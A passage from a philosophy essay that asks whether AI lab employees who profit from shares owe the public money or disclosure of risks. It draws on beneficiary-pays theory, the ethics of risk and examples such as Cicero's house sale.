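*Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays* answers with the law firm example. A luck egalitarian can say that the promoted men should give up their undeserved advantage, but only to help unlucky people in general. Most people would think that the men owe something to the women they were promoted over. The intuition that they owe it to these women in particular is the strongest evidence that the wrong matters and not just the luck. *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem* calls this feature of the duty "source sensitivity", because it depends on the gain and the loss having the same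 source.

Knight's theory would also have an odd implication for an AI researcher who gave up a $700,000 salary for options that would probably be worthless. Luck egalitarians usually let people keep what they win on gambles they chose, so the researcher, who knowingly bet on frontier AI, might owe less than a colleague who received the same shares as a surprise bonus. Anyone who finds this backwards has a reason to think that the source of the money matters.

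The non-identity problem, which Caney raised against the beneficiary-pays principle in the climate case, does not apply to AI fortunes, since people made them within their own lifetimes. For older injustices, Barry and Kirby distinguish harms from benefits. Someone who owes her existence to an injustice may be in a weak position to complain about how it harmed her, because she would not exist without it. But it doesn't follow that she can keep all the other benefits it brought her.

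### What people say when asked

Arguments about directedness rest on what most people would think, and philosophers are not always good judges of that. Matthew Lindauer and Christian Barry tested people's judgments in four online experiments, each with about 50 American participants. They modelled the first on a case that Knight used against the beneficiary-pays principle. Walter has received $10,000 through an injustice he had no part in, and nobody can find the people responsible. John, the victim of the injustice, and Hugh, who is just as badly off through bad luck, earn only enough to meet their basic needs. Participants used sliders to divide the money between the three men.

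On average, participants gave John $4,591 and Hugh $2,384, though the two should have received equal amounts if luck were all that mattered. About 64% gave John more than Hugh, 28% gave some of the money away without favouring John, and the rest let Walter keep all of it. Only three of the 47 participants whose answers counted gave John the full $10,000, so most probably weren't treating the money as property stolen from John.

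In the second experiment, Hugh was the victim of a different injustice. The gap grew slightly, with $4,902 for John and $2,299 for Hugh, and 71% of participants favoured John. Participants seem to have thought that Walter owed more to the person at whose expense he had gained, rather than just preferring victims of injustice to victims of bad luck.

The other two experiments tested whether the duty remains if a third party fully compensates everyone who was harmed and Walter still has his $10,000.

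| Experiment | Compared with John, the victim | Average to John | Average to the others | Favoured John |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone with bad luck | $4,591 | $2,384 | 64% |
| 2 | Victim of another injustice | $4,902 | $2,299 | 71% |
| 3 | Both, after full compensation | $3,155 | $1,533 (other victim), $1,486 (bad luck) | 50% |
| 4 | Both, after compensation so full that nobody minds what happened | $3,038 | $1,643 (other victim), $1,174 (bad luck) | 32% |

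John still received the most on average, but the share of participants who favoured him fell to half and then to a third. Barry and Wiens would expect this, since they think a beneficiary has no special duty to a victim whose claim has been met. But many participants still made Walter give up the money and spread it around, which fits Goodin's idea that the gain itself is tainted.

The experiments are good evidence against Knight's claim about what people find intuitive, but weaker evidence for a duty, partly because widely shared intuitions can be wrong. Participants also read that Walter "believes that he should give some of this money away", which makes keeping everything look worse than it otherwise might. And they said how he *should* divide the money, which does not show whether they thought giving was an obligation or just a good deed, a point on which Butt's audiences disagreed.

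Real beneficiaries may also respond differently from people reading about Walter. Zitek, Giurge and Smith (2023) ran seven preregistered studies of Americans who had gained from a bias in their favour. They argue that such people seem untroubled mainly because they fail to notice the unfairness, and that drawing attention to a victim can help them see it. Readers of Walter's case could hardly overlook John, but many people who profit from an injustice never learn whom it harmed, so their feeling no obligation is poor evidence that they have none.

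### Liability without fault

Many people resist the beneficiary-pays principle because it makes someone pay for what she did not do. Couto (2018), in *The Beneficiary Pays Principle and Strict Liability*, replies that the law already does something similar under strict liability, which makes people pay for harm they cause even if they took every possible care. Couto imagines a motorcyclist, Adam, who runs over Betty because a third person pushed her into the road. Betty misses a job interview, and the only other candidate, Jennifer, gets the job. The push led to both Betty's injury and Jennifer's job, and neither Adam nor Jennifer did anything wrong. Couto asks why, if strict liability can make Adam pay, the beneficiary-pays principle should not make Jennifer pay.

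She considers whether two defences of strict liability carry over. One is that somebody innocent has to bear the loss, and leaving all of it with the victim is no fairer. That is true, but it doesn't explain why Jennifer in particular should pay. The same reasoning would allow a rule that everyone who shares Betty's birthday must pay.

Couto has more hope for the idea that a causal connection to a harm can change what a person owes, even without fault. A court that follows every rule and still jails an innocent man for six years owes him at least an apology. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who blamelessly kills a child, and thought there would be something wrong with the driver if he felt no worse about it than a spectator. In Couto's parallel case for beneficiaries, terrorists decide to post cheques for €10,000 to ten random people if they injure enough victims. Someone who receives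 one of the cheques and later meets a victim would surely feel that she owed him something, perhaps the money and certainly an explanation if she planned to keep it.

One objection is that Jennifer, unlike Adam, only received something. Couto answers that people can cause harm passively and benefit actively. A person sitting on a bench may startle a jogger, who falls and gets hurt. And if a country grows rich from an unjust war, a citizen who works nine hours a day may gain more from it than one who works seven. The war example fits AI researchers well, since they worked hard for their gains and may still have profited from a wrong. The bench example helps Couto less, because few people would say that the person on the bench owes the jogger more than any other passer-by does. This suggests that a causal link alone is not enough to create a duty. Couto accepts that only certain links count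 and relies on our judgements about cases to identify them. She therefore concludes only that people who find this defence of strict liability convincing have a strong initial reason to accept the beneficiary-pays principle too. Those who think that the lorry driver should feel terrible but owes nothing can reject both strict liability and the principle.

Her comparison also shows that the principle's defenders disagree about its purpose. The more common view, which Butt shares, is that the duty exists to help victims, so it ends when someone has compensated them or nobody is left to compensate. Others think nobody should keep the proceeds of a wrong, so the beneficiary has to give them up even if she can't identify a single victim. Couto thinks the argument from causal connection favours this second view. The choice matters for frontier AI because the people a catastrophe would harm have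 not yet been harmed.

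## Whether the principle reaches people who profit from a risk they help create

The homeowner with the peacock hedge was on holiday when an enemy tricked the topiarist, and her neighbour had already lost £1,000 by the time she came home. A researcher at a frontier lab, by contrast, works on the models whose dangers she fears. The catastrophe has not happened, and her employer denies doing anything wrong. Any one of these differences might mean that the beneficiary-pays principle does not apply to the researcher, or might change what she owes under it.

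### People who choose to profit

Philosophers make the beneficiary innocent to isolate the effect of the benefit, but her innocence also limits what she owes. On Butt's account, she never has to pay more than she gained. The political philosopher Avia Pasternak argues that people who choose to profit from a wrong lose this protection. Unterreiner's *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan* describes Pasternak's main example, in which a company knowingly signs a contract with an overseas factory whose bosses violate their workers' rights, and the low costs raise the company's profits. If the factory can't pay all the compensation the workers deserve, Pasternak thinks it reasonable to make the company pay more than it earned from the deal. The company could have refused, and in her view it wronged the workers by accepting the benefit.

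If Pasternak is right, the hypothetical researcher could owe more than the $5.2 million she gained from her lab's haste. She turned down a $700,000 salary to take the options, and she has kept them. Some other employees had less of a choice. Someone who joined in 2022 and began to worry in 2026 had accepted most of her stake before she saw anything wrong with it. But a person who joined after reading Coxon's resignation letter knew what the critics feared.

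*Intending to benefit from wrongdoing* (Goodin and Pasternak, 2016) argues that even people who can't avoid a benefit may do wrong by the way they pursue it, because forming and acting on certain intentions to profit from someone else's wrong is wrong in itself. An employee in a lock-up is briefly in this position, since she has to hold most of her shares whatever she thinks of the company. If she pressed her managers to rush out a risky model so that the price would be higher when she could sell, being unable to sell earlier would be no excuse.

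Unterreiner thinks that Pasternak's rule covers too many people. Suppose an anti-smoking campaigner receives more donations when the public hears about more deaths. He benefits voluntarily, since he could have worked in insurance, but it would be odd to demand that he give up his salary and pay a penalty as well. If his diary showed him celebrating teenage deaths because they will pay for a holiday in Cancún, Unterreiner thinks he would have acted wrongly and would owe something, even though his public conduct was the same. Unterreiner concludes that voluntary beneficiaries do wrong only if they mainly aim to enrich themselves.

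A safety researcher who joined a lab to make its models less dangerous resembles the honest campaigner, even if the job has made her rich. But the campaigner has no part in selling cigarettes, so if the researcher's work helps the lab release stronger models, she is closer to a chemist who designs filters for a tobacco company. The chemist may sincerely want to save smokers, and may succeed, but the company pays him because filters help it sell cigarettes. Under Unterreiner's test, probably neither the researcher nor the chemist profits wrongly, but the test doesn't settle whether they owe something for their part in the danger.

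### Whether contributing already explains the duty

Pasternak's factory example is weaker evidence than it looks that profit itself creates duties. The company's orders help keep the factory open, so the company may owe the workers something for supporting the abuse, however little it earned. The same doubt applies to AI researchers. The contributor-pays principle extends naturally from people who cause a harm to people who knowingly create a danger, so a researcher who helps build a dangerous model would have a duty whether or not she profited.

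Defenders of the beneficiary-pays principle designed their examples to exclude people who contributed to the wrong, and *What do the Innocent Beneficiaries of Wrongdoing Owe?* defines the duty as one that a person has because she benefited, not because she caused the wrong or sought the gain. Excluding contributors makes the principle easier to test, but it doesn't show how the principle applies to someone who both contributed and profited.

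One reply is that a duty can have two sources. Someone who borrows a book and promises to return it on Friday owes it to the lender because it is the lender's book and also because she promised. Both reasons hold, but she owes only one book. Likewise, a researcher might have two reasons to pay a sum and owe it only once. Anyone arguing that profit matters in practice therefore needs cases in which it changes how much people owe or who has to pay.

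The clearest cases are those in which the gain is larger than the loss. Unterreiner imagines that A steals B's property, uses it to make C much better off, and returns it with B only slightly worse off. C can keep nearly all of the gain if the purpose of the duty is to compensate victims, but should give it all up if nobody should keep the proceeds of a wrong. Frontier AI is an extreme version of this case. The invented researcher has gained $5.2 million, while the catastrophe that her lab's haste makes more likely has not happened. Since contributors have no harm to repair yet, the redundancy objection is much weaker. But the profit creates a duty only if exposing people to danger can be wrong before anyone gets hurt.

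### When exposing people to danger is already wrong

The researcher profits from her lab's willingness to risk a catastrophe, not from the catastrophe itself, which would probably make her shares worthless. In the hedge case, the homeowner holds roughly what the neighbour lost, but no member of the public has lost $5.2 million to the researcher, and the public's loss, if any, is a loss of safety.

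Hansson (2004) argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that a risky act can be wrong even if it turns out well. In his example, an engineer has to decide whether to reinforce a bridge before a single very heavy load crosses it. Without reinforcement, the bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing. She does nothing, and the load gets across safely. Judged only by the result, she did the right thing, which few people would accept. This standard also gives her no help in deciding what to do, because she can't know the result in advance.

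The opposite view is that any chance of killing someone violates their rights. Nobody could then drive a car, since every driver slightly endangers everyone else in town. Hansson cites Robert Nozick's objection to avoiding this result by ignoring chances below some limit. Traditional theories of rights count even stealing a penny as a violation, so they have no obvious basis for choosing a limit for tiny probabilities.

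Risk analysts usually add up expected harms instead. In another of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. A repairman can stop the leak but would have a 90% chance of dying. The alternative is to let the gas out, which gives each of 10,000 people nearby a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. The expected toll is 0.9 deaths if he goes in and ten if he doesn't, yet Hansson thinks a rational person might refuse to send him because it would be unfair to him. Adding up expected harms also ignores who benefits. People living near a polluting factory may bear all of its health risks but receive only a small share of its economic benefits.

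Hansson holds that risking someone else's life to get rich is morally different from risking one's own. He proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that this right can be overridden when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person at risk. Ordinary driving plausibly passes this test, because drivers endanger one another and all get to travel.

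It is harder to see how frontier AI meets Hansson's condition. A farmer who never uses an AI model faces the same chance of extinction as the researcher who holds $10 million in options. Supporters of the labs can answer that new medicines and cheaper goods will eventually reach the farmer too. They may, but that depends on prices, taxes and public services that the labs mostly don't control. The condition concerns the advantage of each person at risk, so a large average benefit would not be enough.

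### Who endangers whom, and who gains

Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, argues that an accident victim has a right to recover losses from a risk greater than, and different in kind from, the risks she imposes in return. Two pilots who share the same airspace endanger each other equally, so neither is liable for a collision unless one of them was negligent. But homeowners don't endanger the planes above them, so a pilot who crashes into a house must pay for the damage even if he flew carefully. Rival labs resemble the two pilots because they endanger one another, while the farmer resembles the homeowner.

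Fletcher excuses people who could not have known about the danger. That excuse would cover a researcher whose model fails in a way nobody could have foreseen, but not employees who publicly estimate the chance of human extinction.

Fletcher considers risks but not benefits, and Slavny (2024) argues in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate* that this is a mistake. In Slavny's view, two other considerations override the imbalance of risks: how far each party could have avoided the danger, and who benefits from the risky activity. Profit is therefore directly relevant to what a contributor owes. Both considerations count against the labs, since the public cannot opt out of a global catastrophe and the staff hold hundreds of billions of dollars in shares.

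Whether someone benefits from creating a risk might matter. Suppose two pilots fly the same route equally carefully, one an unpaid volunteer carrying blood to a hospital and the other selling expensive sightseeing trips. If each crashes into a house, Fletcher's test gives the same result for both. Many people would still think it more important that the sightseeing pilot pay, because he endangered the people below for his own profit.

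The legal scholar Gregory Keating reaches a similar conclusion about businesses. He argues that fairness requires everyone who benefits from a risky activity to share the cost of its accidents, even when this is less efficient than leaving the victims to bear it. An injured person's loss doesn't shrink because other people saved money. On this view a lab may run some risks as long as it pays for the damage, which spreads the cost to its owners and customers. That could work for a cyberattack that shuts down a few hospitals, but not for human extinction, which would leave nobody to compensate, or for a disaster that cost more than the company was worth.

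Fletcher and Keating mainly address who should pay after an accident, which doesn't show that taking the risk was wrong. Häggström (2025) argues that it was wrong in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He imagines sitting in a taxi with two members of his family as a bridge begins to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was then about to release OpenAI's model GPT-5. A new model could bring benefits far greater than five minutes saved, but it puts eight billion lives at risk instead of four, and nobody knows the probability. The driver also asked his passengers first, which Altman did not do.

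Häggström admits that some risks are too small to matter. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he takes very seriously, but he doubts that such calculations settle the question when the probability is so low. He puts the current danger from AI in double-digit percentages and thinks developers should have to show before release that the danger is small.

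Consent cannot mean that everyone has a veto, since one objector could then stop any large project. Häggström instead wants collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. Nothing like this had happened when he wrote. Hansson also considers individual vetoes unworkable. It would be unfair to blame the labs for not getting permission from every person on earth, but they are open to criticism if they act as if they needed no permission.

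*Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas, Lacey and Howard, 2025) describes a risk by who decides to take it, who benefits and who is in danger. When one party decides and benefits while another bears the danger, the first has a reason to take too much risk. Drawing on other philosophers' work, the paper argues that this relationship becomes one of domination if the people at risk depend on the decision-maker and no effective rules limit the decision-maker's power over them. For instance, a self-driving taxi's passengers chose to get in, but pedestrians cannot stop the company from using their streets except by campaigning to make it illegal.

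Users of AI models are somewhat like the passengers, and the farmer a pedestrian. The researcher is harder to classify because she benefits but would die in the same catastrophe as everyone else, and her managers decide which models to release. Sharing the danger gives her a reason for caution that a factory owner who lives far from the pollution lacks. But it doesn't make the arrangement fair to the farmer, because she accepted the danger along with $10 million in options, while he has received no comparable benefit and nobody has asked whether he accepts it.

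These theories differ in their details, but most imply that exposing the public to a risk of catastrophe is already wrong if the risk is substantial, the public has had no real say and the benefits go largely to the people creating the danger. The victims would then be everyone at risk. Barry and Wiens's account would apply to the researcher only if exposure to the danger counts as a wrongful harm and receiving and keeping her shares helps to sustain that harm.

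### If the labs are right

Many people at frontier labs would accept most of this reasoning but deny that it condemns them. They argue that dangerous AI is coming anyway and that careful builders should build it first. Unterreiner discusses an example from Victor Tadros with the same structure. C is about to do 12 units of damage to A, and B can prevent this only by doing 7 units to A first. B does so and owes A nothing, because A would otherwise have been worse off.

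The example supports a lab only if its work prevents the greater harm. B's blow stops C's, but a lab that trains a powerful model doesn't stop its rivals from training theirs. It might still reduce the danger in other ways, such as by discovering safety techniques that its rivals adopt. But Häggström points out that this kind of reasoning has repeatedly produced new competitors. The founders of DeepMind wanted superintelligence to benefit humanity, OpenAI grew partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and Anthropic and xAI grew out of distrust of OpenAI, but these companies cannot all be the most careful one.

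Unterreiner also describes a version in which B has no interest in protecting A, his longtime enemy, and wants to be the one who hurts him. The damage is again 7 units instead of 12, but here B does seem to owe A compensation. If so, the labs' defence may be available to some employees but not others. A researcher who joined Anthropic because she thought it the safest company can appeal to it more easily than a colleague who does identical work but would have joined the most careless company for a larger stake.

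Another defence is that the benefits are worth the risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström discusses, would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, because other dangers also threaten humanity and AI might remove them. With eight billion people alive, that is 160 million expected deaths. Aaronson's figure covers AI development as a whole, and Häggström warns against labs applying it separately to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

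A trade that benefits people may still be objectionable if someone imposes it on them without asking. Butt quotes Robert Goodin's complaint about "forcibly push[ing] people along their indifference curves", which means replacing what they have with something they would value equally, without letting them make that choice themselves. Goodin's point would apply to a lab that exposed the public to danger and offered cheaper medicine in return, even if most people would have agreed.

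If the labs are right that they have done nothing wrong, the beneficiary-pays principle in its usual form doesn't apply, because there is no wrong for anyone to benefit from. An old American case suggests that people who profit might still owe something. A captain kept his ship tied to a dock during a two-day storm, when sailing would have been foolhardy, and the ship did $500 of damage to the dock. The court agreed that he had acted reasonably but made the ship's owner pay, because the captain had deliberately used someone else's property to save the ship. Fletcher explains the decision by the imbalance of risks between ship and dock, and thinks that the owners of two ships tied to the same buoy would owe each other nothing. But those owners would also benefit equally from the buoy, so his comparison doesn't show whether the shipowner had to pay because of the risk or because of the benefit.

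Butt considers extending his principle to losses that involve no wrongdoing, whether they come from bad luck or from people who could not have known the harm they were doing, as with much of the early burning of coal. He thinks it may still be wrong to keep a benefit that came from such a loss if the connection is obvious enough. The reasons would be weaker than after a wrong, and he leaves open whether they amount to a duty. For a researcher, this would probably matter only after an accident, because a justified risk that harms nobody leaves no loss to share. The strongest case that she owes something now therefore depends on the risk being wrong.

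### Two researchers who differ only in their shares

Assume, then, that the lab is wrong to take the risk. Call the invented researcher Mara, and give her a colleague, Ines, who joined the same team on the same day. They have done the same work for the same salary and know the same things about the models. Mara has $10 million in options, but Ines has none because she works for an agency that cannot give her shares. Suppose criminals use one of the lab's models to help shut down a city's hospitals, and the lab goes bankrupt after Mara has sold her shares. Does she owe the patients more than Ines does?

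Many people would say that Mara owes more, but perhaps only because she is rich. To rule this out, suppose that Ines has inherited $10 million from an aunt who made it in furniture. The two women can now afford to pay the same amount, and neither contributed more to the risk. If Mara still owes more, the reason must be where her money came from. There are four possible views of how her profit affects what she owes.

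| View of profit | Mara, who contributed and has shares | Ines, who contributed and has none | An heir, who has shares but did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate ground of duty | Owes for contributing and for profiting | Owes for contributing | Owes for profiting |
| Strengthens the duty of contributors | Owes more than Ines | Owes for contributing | Owes nothing on this basis |
| A sign of something else that matters | Owes the same as Ines | Owes the same as Mara | Owes nothing on this basis |
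| Irrelevant | Owes the same as Ines | Owes the same as Mara | Owes nothing on this basis |

The first two views differ on an heir like the former colleague's daughter, who inherits a block of stock, because she has profited without contributing to the risk.

A large stake might be evidence that someone had great influence over the models, or that she was in it for the money, but it is an unreliable sign at the labs, where early hires hold far more than later ones who do the same work. Altman's lack of equity doesn't show that he lacked influence over OpenAI. It would usually be better to find out directly what someone did and why. If profit were only a sign of these facts, it would stop mattering once we knew them, and in this example we do.

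Heyward's point that a decent person who has hurt someone helps without first checking whether she profited supports the view that profit is irrelevant. The point is surely right about whether Mara should help, but it doesn't settle how she and Ines should divide the cost. Suppose two equally reckless drivers race on a public road and together injure a pedestrian, who needs $100,000. A sponsor has paid one of them $60,000 for a video of the race. The pedestrian should get $100,000 whether or not anyone made money. But if the drivers pay $50,000 each, the sponsored driver still gains $10,000 from the race that injured the pedestrian. It seems fairer for her to pay at least $60,000 and for the other driver to pay the rest.

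If this is the right way to see the race, profit affects how contributors divide a bill without making it larger. This answers the redundancy objection, because Mara and Ines owe the patients something for contributing, and Mara should pay more of it because she profited. The same reasoning could apply before any accident to the costs of making the models safer, though it is less clear whether it could also give Mara a greater duty to speak publicly. A critic might reply that the sponsored driver deserves more blame for racing for money, not a larger share of the bill. But the $10,000 would look just as bad if the sponsor had paid her unexpectedly after the race, when it could not have been her motive.

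It is harder to decide whether profit can also create a duty by itself, as it must if the heir owes anything. *The Normative Implications of Benefiting from Injustice* (2014) argues that benefiting can create a strong requirement to give up the gain, even for innocent people, but only if other factors are present. Lindauer and Barry's experiments suggest that many people would ask something of the heir, since participants wanted Walter to give money to the man at whose expense he had gained. Butt would also ask something of the heir if nobody else could pay. The question doesn't need an answer for Mara and Ines, because they both contributed to the risk.

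### Users, savers and everyone else

If profit can add to what people owe, almost everyone could owe something to the public. Office workers use AI models to write reports, patients benefit from drugs that researchers found with AI, and people with pensions own shares in AI companies through investment funds. A principle that put them all in debt to the public would be hard to believe, and since they are most of the public, they would largely owe the money to themselves.

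Some of these gains are smaller than they look. Suppose a saver's pension fund bought her $2,000 of Anthropic shares at the listing price of $83. If a slower and safer Anthropic would have listed at $41.50, the fund would have paid $1,000 for the same number of shares, which would have been worth $1,000. Anthropic's haste had therefore earned her nothing by the listing date, because the gain went to people who already held shares or options. She would profit from later increases, but a 10% rise would earn her $200 and Mara about $1.04 million.

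Other gains are too loosely connected to the risk. Unterreiner imagines that an armed robbery delays Jenny's train, so she buys a lottery ticket to pass the time and wins a million dollars. She would not have won without the robbery, yet it seems a stretch to call her winnings a benefit from injustice. A café owner whose trade grows as a nearby lab hires more staff is in a similar position. A patient whose new drug came from an AI model has a closer connection, and it would not be absurd to say that the patient has benefited from the race. Duus-Otterström discusses the significance of a "common source" for one person's benefit and another's loss, but requiring one would still leave a great many beneficiaries.

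The view that profit strengthens contributors' duties covers fewer people, because it leaves out anyone who has no part in creating the risk. Users have a small part, since their payments help fund the next model, but each payment makes almost no difference to the danger. Pension savers rarely choose the companies they own. Mara, by contrast, has knowingly worked on the models for four years. A safety researcher whose work makes the models less dangerous overall may have contributed nothing to the risk, in which case she would have no contributor's duty for her stake to strengthen.

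An accountant who joined Anthropic in 2022 might hold more than $80 million in shares by Benson's estimates, eight times as much as Mara, without ever having trained a model. She contributes to the risk by keeping the company running, but probably less than Mara does. If profit can strengthen a contributor's duty but not create one, the accountant may owe less than Mara despite having gained far more. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has to treat profit as a separate source of duty, and then explain why the heir, the patient and perhaps the saver don't owe something too.

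## How a duty to pay could become a duty to tell

If profit affects how contributors should share costs, Mara should pay more than Ines toward making her lab's models safe. But a principle for sharing costs does not by itself oblige anyone to disclose anything.

### Preventing a harm that nobody could repair

Butt writes about obligations to "lessen or rectify" the effects of a wrong. Rectifying them means compensating the victims afterwards, which is impossible if a catastrophe kills everyone. So Mara has to provide whatever she owes the people at risk before any catastrophe, by lessening the danger.

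Karhu, in *Proportionality in the Liability to Compensate*, argues that if a person would have to bear a certain cost to compensate someone she injured, she must bear the same cost beforehand to prevent the injury. For example, a backpacker who breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to keep warm must pay for it, and Karhu sees nothing wrong with the owner fitting a card machine to the door that charges hikers for the damage as they enter. Karhu also thinks it would be unfair for a victim who is physically unable to defend herself to have a weaker claim than one who can. By the same reasoning, people whom a disaster would kill should not have a weaker claim than people who would survive and could sue.

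The argument is about people who cause injuries, so it applies to Mara as a contributor but not to an heir who has only received shares. The cabin example also assumes the damage is certain. An AI catastrophe isn't certain, but we can allow for that by counting expected deaths, as Häggström does.

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that one lab with 5,300 employees adds a 1% chance that all eight billion people die. That is 80 million expected deaths, or about 15,000 per employee. If Mara gave up her whole $10 million, it would come to about $660 for each expected death in her share. Divided among everyone alive, her money would come to an eighth of a cent each. Even if all the employees together gave up $232 billion, the amount Anthropic's employees held at the listing, each person on earth would get $29 for a 1% chance of being killed. Splitting the deaths equally among employees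 is crude, since managers, investors and rival labs are responsible too. But if Mara's share were a hundredth as large, she would still have only $66,000 for each expected death.

This shortfall leaves Mara owing more only if her duty is not capped at what she gained. Goodin and Barry, in *Benefiting from the Wrong-doing of Others*, cap an innocent beneficiary's duty in this way, as Butt does. Once he has given up his gain, his "duty has been fully done", even if the victim has recovered very little. A wrongdoer normally has to make good the whole loss, however little she earned from it. If Mara's duty is likewise scaled to the harm, no payment she could make would be enough, and she would also owe whatever else she can reasonably do to reduce the danger. Karhu thinks there is a limit to what even wrongdoers must sacrifice, so that nobody has to sell a kidney to repair a neighbour's mailbox.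 But that limit does little to reduce the duty of someone who is helping to endanger eight billion people.

Mara can offer what she knows as well as money. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, argues that it often makes sense to pay for delay when a loss would be irreversible, because people can learn more before they commit. They will learn more slowly if those who already understand the danger say nothing.

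This does establish a duty to speak, but the duty rests on Mara's contribution. Ines has contributed as much and knows as much, so she owes a warning too. Profit matters in deciding who should take the risks of giving it. A researcher who speaks out may lose her job and her unvested shares, and may have to pay lawyers. If one warning from the team would be enough, it seems fair that Mara should take those risks, since she has made $10 million from the danger and Ines has made nothing. Or Mara could pay the lawyers if Ines would rather give the warning. Mara's profit is therefore a reason for her to go first, but it doesn't give her a duty to warn that Ines lacks.

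A warning may also achieve nothing. Häggström recalls that OpenAI, in its 2023 report on GPT-4, described the model as "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources on its own, and said that these risks needed further research. OpenAI admitted this uncertainty and released the model anyway. If the purpose of a warning is to prevent harm, the duty to warn is only as strong as the chance that somebody will act on the warning.

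### Knowing what one is exposed to

Suppose a merchant keeps explosives in a barn in the middle of a village and earns $50,000 a year from them. He feels uneasy about this, so he pays the whole $50,000 into the village fund each year, without telling anyone about the explosives. The villagers are richer, but because they don't know about the danger, they can't move their children out of the house next door, campaign to have the barn emptied, or tell him that $50,000 isn't enough. Most people would think he still has a duty to tell them.

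Frontier labs expose the public to danger on terms the public has not seen. Hansson's condition is that a system of risk-taking should work to the advantage of each person exposed, and those people can check this only if they know what the risk is. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders draws on three years in OpenAI's safety teams to argue that anyone taking a decision that risks disaster should seek the broadest legitimate authority they can, and should at least involve some people who don't have vast amounts of money or power at stake. Those people would need information that is mostly held inside the labs. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), most of what outsiders learn about developers' practices is what the developers have deliberately released.

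The danger alone explains most of this duty. If the merchant stored the explosives free of charge for a mountain-rescue team, the villagers would still need to know about them. Profit adds to the duty because people who bear a risk can reasonably ask for a share of what it earns, and they can't do that if they don't know about the profit. A merchant who profits should therefore tell them what he earns as well as what is in the barn.

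Mara could object that the merchant in this story is her employer, and that the lab should do the telling because it decides which models to release. Butt would agree that the lab comes first, and he discusses wrongdoers who are unable to act, not ones who refuse. But the difference hardly matters to the villagers. If the merchant won't talk and his well-paid assistant knows about the explosives, they would expect the assistant to tell them. Goodin and Barry also hold that, after the wrongdoer, responsibility falls next on people who contributed to the wrong, as Mara has.

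Her objection does succeed where the lab has already disclosed the risk. Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risks to humanity, so an employee who only repeated that would add very little. The employee would still owe the public any important facts that the lab had left out or toned down.

### Making money from silence

In *De Officiis*, the Roman statesman Cicero describes Claudius, who owned a tall house in Rome. The augurs, priests who looked for omens in the sky, ordered him to pull down the parts that blocked their view. Claudius immediately put the house up for sale. The buyer, Calpurnius, received the same order and carried it out, then discovered that Claudius had known about it before the sale. The judge made Claudius pay for the loss. Cicero took the verdict to establish that a seller must reveal any defect he knows of, and he thought it wrong in general for anyone to "take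 advantage of his neighbour's ignorance".

Cicero's principle ties the duty to speak to profit much more closely than the other arguments do. Suppose Mara knows something that, if she published it, would lead to new regulation that cut the share price by 10%. Her silence is worth about $1.04 million to her. Ines has no shares and earns nothing by keeping quiet. Both may have a duty to tell the public, but only Mara is taking advantage of people who don't know.

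It isn't clear that the public's ignorance keeps the price up. Critics quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) suspect the opposite, that labs exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would suit companies already in the lead. Coxon's post predicting human extinction had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026). Ten weeks later Anthropic listed above the price range it had expected, though the price might have been higher without the post. Fear of extinction might not lower the price, because extinction would wipe out every other investment too, so an investor who fears it has no reason to prefer a bank's shares to a lab's.

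Investors have more to fear from lawsuits, delays and regulation. A specific revelation, such as a failed safety test or a skipped review, is more likely to cause these than an estimate of the chance of extinction. Cicero's principle therefore applies best to particular facts a lab would prefer to keep private, and hardly at all to fears that everyone has already heard. One of his own cases illustrates the difference. Marius Gratidianus sold a house back to Sergius Orata, the man he had bought it from, without mentioning a legal burden on the property. In court, Gratidianus's advocate argued that Orata had known about the burden all along, so nobody had deceived him.

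### Giving the money away and saying nothing

Suppose Mara sells her shares, gives away the whole $10 million and never speaks about the danger. She might say she now owes the public no more than if she had never profited.

It matters who receives the money. *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem* defends a kind of debt owed to the victims of one particular wrong. A gift to a malaria charity might save many lives, but it would not pay that debt. A gift to AI safety research comes closer to paying it. Goodin and Barry imagine ten students who got into Harvard through bribes and together displaced one applicant. They think all ten should give up what they gained, and that any money left after compensating the applicant could go towards preventing future bribery.

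A donation might even do more good than a warning. On the invented figures above, Mara would make up for her share of the expected deaths if her $10 million cut the chance of extinction by about one in 530,000. Nobody could measure such a small change, but it isn't absurd to hope that good research would achieve it. If it did, the donation could settle her debt as far as prevention is concerned. She would still have a reason to share any important information she had, because telling people would not use up the money.

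A donation does not make the terms fair, as the merchant's payments to the village fund show. It is a better answer to the charge of profiting from ignorance, since someone who holds no shares earns nothing from silence. But Claudius could not have made things right with Calpurnius by giving the price of the house to a temple, because Calpurnius would still have had to demolish part of the house. Similarly, if Mara sold her shares to people who would not have bought them knowing what she knew, donating the proceeds would not help those buyers.

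A more general reply is that a duty to pay never implies a duty to confess. People can settle some debts in private. A thief who regrets stealing a wallet could post it back anonymously with all the cash inside, and the owner would lose very little by never learning who took it.

Anonymous payment looks much worse in Goodin and Barry's main example. A man of 50 finds proof among his late father's papers that his father bribed an official to get him into Harvard. The applicant he displaced became a car mechanic, was in and out of jail, and led an unhappy life. If the son sent the mechanic an anonymous cheque, the mechanic would never learn that someone had cheated him. He could not judge whether the cheque was enough, or ask for more from public funds, which Goodin and Barry suggest as a way to cover the rest of a victim's loss. They think he has an enforceable claim to the son's gains, but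 he could not enforce it without knowing about it.

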